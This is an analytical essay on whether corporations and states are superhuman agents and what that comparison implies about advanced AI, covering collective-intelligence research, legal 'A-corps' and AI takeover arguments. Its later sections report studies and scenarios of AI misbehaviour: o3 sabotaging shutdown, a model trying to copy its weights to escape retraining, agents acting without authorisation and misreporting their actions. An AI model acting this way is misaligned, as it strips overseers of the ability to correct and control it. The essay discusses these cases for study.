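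The price of a large company's shares comes close to passing the first test. You can't reliably predict that it will rise by 10 per cent next month, because anybody who could would buy the shares now and push the price up. The company itself doesn't pass, because its share price often falls after it does something foolish, which means outsiders saw the mistake at once.

Some companies have run internal markets in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and reported in 2015 that the markets' forecasts were better than those of the companies' own experts. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies use them, and suggests that this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

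Companies do worse on the second test. One comment under AI Impacts' article gives the example of a company whose share price jumps when it dismisses its chief executive. Investors had often known for years that he was a mistake, but they couldn't earn anything by correcting it. Anyone who spots an error in a price can profit by trading, which removes the error, but most people who spot an error in a company's strategy can only suggest a change. A rich enough investor can buy the company and replace the managers, but that is slow and expensive. The supermarket chains that gave up millions by charging the same price in every town are a measured case of the same failure.

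The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. Someone replied that efficiency is relative. An imperfect chess program can still be instrumentally efficient relative to a grandmaster, meaning that the grandmaster will never find a better move than the program's by thinking about the board. Likewise, a company may plan better than most people would in its place even if some clever analyst can outthink it. The analyst's success shows that the company is not efficient relative to every human, but leaves open how it compares with any one person.

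The examples also rely partly on hindsight. Thousands of people criticise every large company, and some of them will turn out to be right. A company fails Yudkowsky's test only if somebody can repeatedly identify its errors in advance. The pricing studies meet that standard better than stories about bad chief executives.

### Does a group have an IQ?

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1920s, and AI Impacts lists several of the experiments. Groups usually did better. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than people working alone, partly because members caught one another's mistakes. In 1938 Robert Thorndike found that groups outperformed individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust found that groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no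 better than pairs.

These results are less impressive than they sound. If one person in five can solve a puzzle alone, a random group of four includes at least one solver 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The group will beat the average individual even if the other three members only recognise the answer. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this point about Shaw's puzzles in 1955. To show that a group is superhuman, an experiment would have to compare it with the best individuals available, and most of these experiments didn't.

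A newer line of research starts from the finding in IQ testing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a single number, the *general factor*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* whether groups have something similar. They gave 40 groups of three people tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, and then had each group play draughts against a computer.

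Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, called the *c factor*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. A group's score on the *c factor* correlated at 0.52 with its result at draughts. The average and highest IQs in the group predicted that result much less well. In a second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, a similar factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation.

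Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions this way.

Much of the 43 per cent comes from the small number of tests. If five tests each have a correlation of 0.28 with one another, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 per cent, of the variation. With ten such tests it would account for 35 per cent. Even with five unrelated tests it would account for 20 per cent. The correlation of 0.28 is therefore the finding that matters, and it is modest.

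Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which on average accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in groups' scores. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. But all 22 studies came from the same team and used the same set of online tests, and only about half had been published.

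Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed 19 samples from studies of the c factor in *g versus c* (2021). Every attempt by Woolley and people who had worked with her reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between groups. In the smaller set of studies that also measured members' IQ, average IQ had almost no correlation with group performance (0.06), which favours the c factor, but earlier reviews of a much larger literature had put that correlation at 0.28.

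Some critics doubt that the factor exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six of the samples and concluded that they didn't support a general factor. A few bored groups can make one seem to exist, because a group that isn't trying does badly on everything. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accept that groups differ in general ability but think that members' IQ explains about 80 per cent of the differences, so the group itself adds little. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, roughly knowledge and reasoning, fitted better than one, but 29 groups are too few to settle the question.

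Woolley's side has also moved away from a single number. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 1,356 groups and now favour a general factor with three parts beneath it: collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model described established groups especially well, since they had had time to learn how to work together. Because the reanalysis uses their own data, it doesn't answer the complaint about independent replication.

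None of this research compares a group with a person. A c factor ranks groups against other groups, just as an IQ test can show which of two children reasons better without showing that either reasons better than an adult. The groups also had only two to six members, and most worked together for a few hours, whereas a firm such as ExxonMobil has thousands of members, written procedures and years of practice. The research gives some reason to think that how people work together affects a group's performance independently of how clever they are, which supports the view that the ability belongs to the group, but it gives almost no information about how intelligent such a firm is.

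### Oil wells, novels and warehouses

Around the end of 2012, Sebastian Benthall, a researcher in information science, argued that organisations are already superhuman and already improve themselves. His post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, responds to the fear that an AI cleverer than its makers would keep redesigning itself to be cleverer until nobody could control it. Benthall thought anyone who accepted this argument should also apply it to organisations, counting their computers as part of them.

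He had put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser meant by superhuman intelligence an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, including social manipulation and composing music. He granted that some organisations are better than a typical person at, say, digging oil wells. But they aren't usually the best at writing novels or proving theorems, and their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. (Benthall quotes these remarks with the word "organization" in place of the one that Muehlhauser had used.)

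Benthall replied that we should judge an agent only on the skills its goals require, so it doesn't matter that an oil company can't write a symphony. He added that organisations own warehouses full of computers, and that many do AI research or pay others to do it.

The first reply goes too far, because by that standard a chess program would be about as intelligent as anything can be. Muehlhauser's own standard may be too strict, since people's fears about oil companies have nothing to do with skill at writing novels. If the worry is that an organisation will get its way against the people around it, the relevant skills are planning, persuasion and acquiring money. Firms are good at persuasion when they can divide the work, for example by sending a lobbyist to every legislator's office. Their overall strategy, as Yudkowsky says, seems to be more like Go, and is often worse than what their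 cleverest employee would have chosen.

Benthall's point about computers has become stronger since he made it, because any company can now beat the world champion at Go by running a program. Whether that ability belongs to the company or the program is the same question as whether a brilliant designer's ability belongs to the designer or the firm. Miles assumes for simplicity that companies don't use AI systems, since comparing AI with companies that use AI would be circular.

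Benthall and Yudkowsky partly mean different things by self-improvement. Benthall's examples are hiring analysts, installing software and buying more computing power, all of which organisations do. Yudkowsky says companies show little interest in improving how they think at a basic level. Most of a company's thinking happens in its employees' brains, which it can't redesign, and its attempts to improve the rest often end in more bureaucracy.

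For self-improvement to become explosive, each improvement must lead to a larger one. Suppose an organisation's first reform raises its performance by 5 points. If each reform makes the next a tenth smaller, all the reforms together can never add more than 50 points. If each makes the next a tenth larger, fifty reforms add about 5,800 points. Benthall shows that organisations improve, but gives no evidence that each improvement leads to a larger one. Organisations can also miss simple improvements, as did the Indian textile firms that gained 17 per cent from basic management advice.

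One commenter replied to Benthall that organisations suffer from severely diminishing returns. The commenter cited the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that companies tend to earn less per employee as they grow, whereas cities become more productive per person. Another commenter answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Diminishing returns only mean that each additional unit of effort yields less than the last. Total output can still grow enormously, as it did in the twentieth century.

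Science is perhaps the largest case of people pooling their intelligence, and readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how well it scales. One of them used several lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, since scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what other scientists produce. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had become harder. The first graphene paper reported a fairly simple experiment and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking perfectly clean sheets of graphene and another material, placing wires at exact points, and then destroying the surface underneath.

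The estimate is unpublished and depends on which advances the lists include. Both explanations could be partly true. If organisation is the bottleneck, a better way to organise research could speed it up enormously, which is close to the growth Benthall had in mind. If the easy discoveries are running out, science would keep slowing down even if it were much better organised.

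## How an AI system would differ from a corporation or a state

Organisations are limited in many ways because they consist of people, who think at human speed, explain themselves in meetings and eventually leave. An AI system would escape some of those limits, but it would also lack some of the restraints that people provide, such as objecting to what their organisation is doing.

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on corporations ends with a list of ways a paperclip maximiser would differ from a company. Much of the list is conjecture because nobody has built such a machine, and several items describe only what it "can potentially" do. Another item, that the machine would want to turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, follows from the thought experiment's description and is not evidence about any real system. But some items rest on facts about software, for example that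 anyone who has the files can copy them exactly.

### Nobody inside to refuse

A company can do only what enough of its people will go along with. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have at times treated outsiders as a psychopath would, but says that even their staff might balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips. He can imagine a board somehow manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that would do this, but most companies don't act against the personal interests of all their managers, staff and owners at once.

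People inside an organisation can also reveal its secrets. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, an American tobacco company, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. The company was still denying this in public in 1994, when Merrell Williams, who had worked on its files as a paralegal, leaked thousands of pages of them. States also depend on their staff to follow orders. East Germany had kept its citizens behind the Berlin Wall for 28 years when Harald Jäger, an officer at one of the crossings, opened the gate to a growing crowd in November 1989 without orders.

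This restraint is strongest for long plans. Suppose 100 people know about a harmful plan and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing it. The plan has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for a year (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret for ten. The tobacco company kept its secret for three decades, so its staff must have been much less likely to talk than this example assumes. But the longer a plan takes, the more time people have to change their minds about it.

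An AI system would have no employees inside it. For now it would still depend on people outside it, who run the data centres, pay for the electricity and often approve important actions. AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, but copies of one model are less independent of each other than people are. If 100 clerks receive an order and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. If 100 copies of a model receive the same order in the same words, and each has the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, they will tend to refuse together or obey together, so the chance that at least one refuses could be close to 5 per cent.

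### Faster thinking, same seasons

Yudkowsky's imaginary machine could think much faster than any person, which no company can do. AI agents already have a modest version of this advantage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would work through several drafts. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast agents would be at running a business. The much greater speeds Yudkowsky imagines are a guess about future machines.

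Speed helps an agent act before anyone can stop it. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, with computers doing much of the trading, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it within roughly half an hour, less time than a corporate board needs to convene.

Speed helps less with goals that are decades away, because much of the waiting is for things other than thought. If half of a fifty-year project consists of waiting for trees to grow, courts to rule or drug trials to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would leave 25 years of it. Fast thinking might even make an agent plan less far ahead. Suppose that a system thinks 100 times as fast as a person and that an outcome loses 1 per cent of its weight for each year of the system's own thinking. An outcome one calendar year away would then be 100 years of thinking away and would keep only 37 per cent of its weight.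 Nobody knows whether an AI system would discount the future in this way, but a faster agent would not necessarily look further ahead.

### Talking and thinking

People in a company have to put what they know into words to share it. Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, in languages as different as Japanese and English. Some of the chips that run AI systems can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with their neighbours, over a hundred billion times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since most of what the chips exchange is intermediate arithmetic, but the gap would still be large after a substantial correction.

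Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system could solve problems that need "one BIG brain", such as choosing a move in Go. The success of Go programs supports this conclusion for Go, but whether a larger system would gain as much at business strategy or diplomacy is conjecture.

If an AI system passed instructions along with little loss, the effect on long-range goals could be considerable. In the illustration of Williamson's control loss, about two-fifths of an intention was lost over five levels of management. If 99.9 per cent survived each level, the loss over five levels would be about half of one per cent.

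Many current AI systems consist of several agents that send one another messages in ordinary language. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, for example, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task, according to its developer. These agents have to summarise information for one another and can misunderstand the summaries, much as people in an office do. Information can move quickly within each agent, but mostly not between agents.

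### Copies that may not get along

Exact copying is the most certain of these differences, because people already copy software every day. A shortage of trusted managers held back the Indian textile firms, but a firm whose manager was a program could run a thousand copies of it for the price of the computers. Copying also helps a goal last, since a stored copy can replace a deleted one.

Yudkowsky adds that the copies would be perfectly cooperative, which is much less certain. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) explains why, using the idea of an *indexical* goal, which an agent achieves only if it does the thing itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does. If a model's goal is that users get help, any of its copies can achieve that goal by helping them. If its goal is to be the one who helps, its copies are competitors with identical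 talents.

There is little evidence about which kind of goal current models have. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more when the instructions said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But any sentence about never running again might make a model more likely to act like a character who is afraid to die.

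### Rewriting its own workings

A company can't redesign its employees' brains, but an AI system runs on code and learned parameters that someone could change. Yudkowsky expects such changes to bring much larger returns than a company gets from reorganising itself. If he is right, a system with a goal fifty years away could make plans that rely on abilities it didn't yet have.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) describes an 11-week study that METR carried out in 2026 of how much Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses AI to develop better AI. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used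 for training. Human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants.

These findings deserve some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The findings also describe a company whose staff use one model to help build the next, not a system that redesigns itself. A comparison of two periods can't show whether each improvement leads to a larger one, as an explosive process would require.

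An AI system that redesigned itself would face a version of the principal–agent problem, because its successor might be better at everything but have different goals. Shareholders have the same worry about a talented new chief executive, though they can interview candidates before choosing one.

### Whether the goal would last

A company's long-range goals are at risk whenever its leaders change, but an AI system wouldn't need successors. The file that holds a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training that largely determine its behaviour, could be exactly the same in 2076 as it is today. A constitution is less stable, because judges have to interpret its words afresh.

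An AI system might not keep the same goal, though, even if its weights stayed the same. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent's goals as the product of its training data and rewards, its supplier's standing instructions, the user's request and the situation it meets. These sources are vague and often conflict, so a system with the same weights can pursue different goals on different days, much as the same civil servants do under different ministers. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and can retrain one far more quickly than a new chief executive can change a company's culture. AI systems now in use have less durable goals than Norway's oil fund does.

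An AI system's goals could become more stable if it acted to protect them. An agent with a goal has a reason to prevent changes to it, because afterwards it would no longer be working towards the original outcome. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere to escape retraining. The experimenters had given it the opportunity, and nobody knows how often a model would try this in ordinary use. An AI system can certainly be stored exactly, but whether it has a stable, far-reaching goal depends on how people build it and whether they keep the power to change it.

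### Two months ahead

Yudkowsky notes that a company has to deal with rival firms, alliances of firms, governments, public opinion and trading partners, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as clever. He thinks an AI system might leave its rivals behind. If the leading project is two months ahead of the next, and its system begins to think 100 times as fast as a person, that lead amounts to about 17 years of thinking at human speed. The system might then find a way around its lack of money and equipment, for instance by designing organisms or manipulating people, and no longer need to bargain with anybody.

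This difference is the most speculative, because it depends on most of the others. It requires a large gain in speed, high returns on extra thinking, and rivals that don't make the same leap within two months. Several companies are developing frontier models, and a discovery at one tends to reach the others as people change jobs.

At least one corporation has also had no equals nearby. In 1765 the English East India Company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where no remaining power could stand up to it. A famine in 1769–70 killed perhaps several million people, yet the Company collected more land tax in 1771 than it had in 1768. The British Parliament, which was stronger than the Company, began to regulate it in 1773. If an AI system became far stronger than everyone else, it would escape the restraint of other powers, which has mattered a good deal for firms too.

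### Long tasks and distant goals

Discussions of how far ahead AI systems can work often rely on METR's *time horizons*. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, measures how long skilled people take to do each one, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the figure is better read as the limit of the test than as a measurement of the model.

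Equal multiples on this scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models have continued to improve on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they are weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom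 America adds that the main method of training models by reward is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success at a goal set for 2076 would take decades to confirm.

AI agents do worse on ordinary work than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project.

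None of these numbers measures goal reach. METR's horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long a system can work alone. A model that can do sixteen hours' worth of programming may aim only to make the program pass its tests that afternoon, and someone may spend an hour planting an oak for her great-grandchildren. The horizon is still relevant to ability, because a system that can't handle more than a few hours' worth of work would be bad at pursuing a distant goal if it had one.

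### How many agents is a swarm?

It's often hard to say what counts as a single AI system, even though one sounds more unified than a firm with quarrelling departments. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. You ask an AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from another company, and sends small models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to your door, because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and the others each say they stayed within your instructions.

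Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways to identify who took an action when an AI system is involved. *Thin* identity ties each action to the person or company behind the system, so that a court can hold somebody responsible. *Thick* identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because owners often can't foresee what an AI agent will do, just as a supermarket can't foresee that one of its cashiers will commit murder.

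They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess while Betty carries on, and only a punishment that falls on both will work. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, though the two cases look the same from outside.

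Deciding what counts as one agent is harder with AI systems than with corporations or states. Copies of a model may run for only a minute, models from rival companies can work together, and an agent may change its model, instructions and memories one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals. In August 2026 METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without authorisation, but acting together doesn't by itself make them one agent.

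A single running copy of a model with one task has no departments or board votes, so it may well be more unified than a firm. But the same copy can act quite differently when the wording of its instructions changes, and a corporate board that was this sensitive to wording would not look very coherent. In Palisade's experiment, o3 resisted shutdown less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down than when told to allow "yourself" to be shut down.

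AI systems are easier than firms to test in the way that Jørgensen and colleagues propose. A researcher can restart an AI system from the same state 1,500 times, changing one thing each time, and see whether a single goal predicts what it does. Until researchers have tested many AI systems this way, the claim that they are more unified than firms is a reasonable guess about some of them.

### Companies run by AI systems

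Arbel and colleagues propose using law to create the unity they can't find. Their *A-corp*, short for "algorithmic corporation", would be a company that people own and AI systems run.

1. One or more people register the A-corp in a public register and appear there as its owners.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whatever anyone signs with the key counts in law as an act of the A-corp.
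3. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to read the network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100.
4. Banks and customers check each permission against the register before they deal with the A-corp.

This would solve the problem of thin identity, since every signed act can be traced to the owners. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on their *resource constraint thesis*. To achieve anything, an AI agent needs money, electricity and above all computing power, without which it can't run. If the A-corp holds these resources, its manager has a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

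In one example, an AI agent whose task is to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key to an A-corp, and another agent that wants to send the same traveller to Copenhagen asks to join. The first can let the second book a car to the airport and do nothing else. The second may accept, because it can achieve nothing without resources. If managers share control with the wrong partners, those partners will spend the A-corp's money on other projects. Such A-corps will run out of money and computing power, so the ones that survive will pursue a coherent set of goals.

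Nobody has set up an A-corp, so these arguments are predictions. The argument about incentives seems sound for any AI system that pursues lasting goals. The argument about selection is weaker. Arbel and colleagues say that selection already works this way among ordinary firms, but many of those survive competition despite wasteful managers and muddled aims. Selection might work faster on A-corps, because a successful one could copy its manager exactly and expand by renting more computers. It might also fail because owners keep paying for an incoherent A-corp that they find useful, or because new models change which A-corps do best before the worse ones have gone bankrupt.

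Selection would favour the aim of growing as well as coherence. An A-corp whose only goal was to maintain one town's archive could be perfectly coherent and still lose its computing power to one that aimed to grow.

Arbel and colleagues think the threat of losing its resources would keep an A-corp within the law, whatever its goals. But they would give owners limited liability, at least at first, which weakens the threat. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 considers a shortcut that would earn it $5,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose at most the $15,000 it would then have, so its expected penalty is $1,500, less than the shortcut would earn. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company holds too little money for the risks it takes, and that the law could go further if that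 proved insufficient.

### Tracing a decision

In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) accepts that a state could give AI systems legal personality, as it does companies, but he would rather not create new artificial persons at all. He thinks the analogy with companies fails. Companies are collections of people, and investigators can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders. An AI system is an artefact whose actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell crash victims to sue the car, even though the car would own nothing.

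An A-corp would partly address that worry, since it would own property and have named human owners. Chesterman accepts that companies could hold AI systems if the limits on liability were transparent. The remaining disagreement is about whom the law should try to influence. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer, while Arbel and colleagues think that AI agents make their own decisions and will respond to penalties.

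Chesterman's contrast oversimplifies companies. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, the courts found nobody whose guilt matched the deaths, although everyone involved was human. But the inquiry could ask the crew and managers why nobody had checked that the ship's bow doors were shut. An A-corp's signed records would show which system authorised an action, perhaps more reliably than a ferry company's paperwork, but not why, and the system's own explanation might be false.

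A company with a fifty-year plan has to explain it to the people who will carry it out and to their successors, so the plan appears in budgets, minutes and job descriptions. An AI system with such a plan might not have to explain it to anyone unless it needed help from people or other agents, in which case there would be messages to read. This difference matters more for long-term goals than for short-term ones.

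## What the comparison does and does not show about AI

Writers have drawn at least five conclusions about AI from the comparison with firms and states, some to reassure and others to alarm. Each relies on a different combination of the four steps set out at the start (agency, reach, ability and the inference to AI). This matters because the evidence that firms and states are agents is mixed.

### "We already live with such agents"

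The most comforting conclusion is that far-reaching AI goals would be nothing new:

1. States and corporations are artificial agents with far-reaching goals and superhuman powers.
2. People have lived with them for centuries and have survived.
3. AI systems with far-reaching goals would be agents of the same kind.
4. So people can expect to live with such AI systems too.

Yudkowsky replies, in Arbital's entry on corporations, that a precedent doesn't make a thing harmless. He calls the mistake the "precedented therefore harmless" version of the harmless supernova fallacy. The name refers to an imaginary person who isn't worried about a supernova because we have already learned to live with hydrogen bombs. Both are explosions, but the rules for guarding bombs wouldn't protect anyone from a supernova.

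Yudkowsky says this reply applies only if the differences between companies and AI systems, such as speed and self-improvement, are real and relevant. Someone who expects AI systems to stay about as capable as a large company may be wrong about that, but commits no fallacy by using companies as the precedent. He also warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. For example, one person compares advanced AI to corporations, which humans have survived, while another compares it to the arrival of modern humans in Europe, which the Neanderthals did not survive. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing something about AI itself.

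Humanity's survival under states is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No state could have destroyed humanity before nuclear weapons, so the relevant record starts in 1945. If states had had a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying humanity since then, people would have had about a 44 per cent chance of surviving to 2026, so the nuclear record can't rule out a risk that high. Counting from *Leviathan* in 1651 lowers the chance of survival to about 2 per cent and makes such a risk look unlikely, but only by including centuries when states lacked the means to destroy humanity. Survival has also sometimes involved great loss of life. The leaders of Nazi Germany spoke of a Reich that would last a thousand years, and ending it after twelve took a coalition of other states and tens of millions of deaths.

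This conclusion depends on all four steps, and it is much weaker if group agency is only partial. A company that discounts the future at 8 per cent and changes its plans when it changes its chief executive is a poor precedent for a system that might hold one goal for fifty years. The less unified firms and states turn out to be, the more novel a unified AI system with distant goals would be.

A weaker claim survives. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without anything else gaining it. A town whose only large employer closes may no longer be able to keep its schools open or its young people from leaving, though nobody has taken the town over. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for people to lose control has existed for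 a long time, and that AI far below superintelligence could add to it.

### "Corporations are the real danger"

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang concludes that people who fear AI are worrying about the wrong thing. He starts from an example of Elon Musk's. An AI has the task of picking strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to do it better, and finally destroys civilisation to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang's argument runs roughly as follows:

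1. Technologists who fear AI imagine a system that pursues one goal without limit and ignores the damage.
2. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence favours this picture over others, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract proofs.
3. Technology companies already behave in this way.
4. So the fear reflects how these companies behave, and the companies are what we should worry about.

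Chiang's examples include Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He thinks that both the imaginary AI and the real company lack *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people in charge of a company presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang rejects the theory that companies spread fear of AI to distract the public from their own conduct. Facebook would have gained from such a distraction, but its head, Mark Zuckerberg, was complacent about AI.

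The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered him on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander agrees that a corporation and a superintelligent AI would both optimise for something simple and disregard most of what people value, even while knowing that people value it. But he denies that this resemblance is evidence against the danger of AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. He also distrusts explanations of other people's fears as projection, because anyone can make up a plausible one. Someone could explain Hollywood celebrities' campaigns against global warming as projection of their industry's bad record on sexual harassment, but that would have no bearing on the climate. He also traces the theory of AI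 risk to Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, rather than to Silicon Valley.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which they took to be that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. On that reading, Chiang leaves open whether AI is dangerous. This fits most of the essay. But Chiang also writes that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, don't necessarily reflect a real threat, and that he isn't worried about a superintelligent AI "waking up". He needs a reason for not worrying that doesn't depend on who has the fears.

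His reason is that superintelligence could take almost any form. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, which Stross used to explain why companies all seek money. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared only about proving theorems could prove more of them with more computers and electricity, so it might take resources that people need. Reflecting on its goal wouldn't necessarily stop it. One reader in the MetaFilter discussion *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) pointed out that an AI that wanted only strawberries could consider whether to cover the planet with them and decide that it should.

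Another reader in the same discussion drew the opposite lesson from Chiang's comparison. This reader argued that people have spent enormous effort trying to make large companies serve the public, through economics, politics and regulation, and have largely failed, so it is credible that aligning AI systems will be hard too. Someone replied that the effort was much smaller than that, as anyone could see by counting the lawyers on each side of a regulatory case.

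Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Both dangers can be real, and they can reinforce each other because companies are building the AI. Chiang's later remarks fit this view better. According to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study (*Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*), he traced most of our fears about technology to fears of how capitalism will use it against us. In 2023, he asked how to stop AI from helping corporations make people's lives worse (Schneier on Security, *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, 2023).

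Chiang's warning about companies depends on almost none of the four steps. He says it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services, and this affects other businesses in the same way whether Google is one agent or many thousands of people with one employer. But his dismissal of AI risk depends on the inference from companies to AI, and it fails at that step.

### An argument that would condemn every corporation

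Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, uses corporations to test the standard argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the argument is:

1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals.
2. Most such goals would produce a future about as bad as an empty universe.
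3. A set of these systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.
4. So the future will probably be very bad.

Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Pursuing goals is commercially useful for a company. A company whose only goal is revenue could profit for a while and later have enough influence to seriously harm society, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goal they intend. Large companies also have far more resources than individuals. If the original argument is sound, it seems that corporations will very probably destroy nearly everything of value. Since hardly anyone believes that, Grace concludes that the original argument must be missing something.

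She expects people to reply that corporations consist of people, aren't smart enough, or aren't coherent enough. She doesn't reject these replies, but she argues that anyone who relies on them has to add them to the argument about AI and then show that AI systems will be different.

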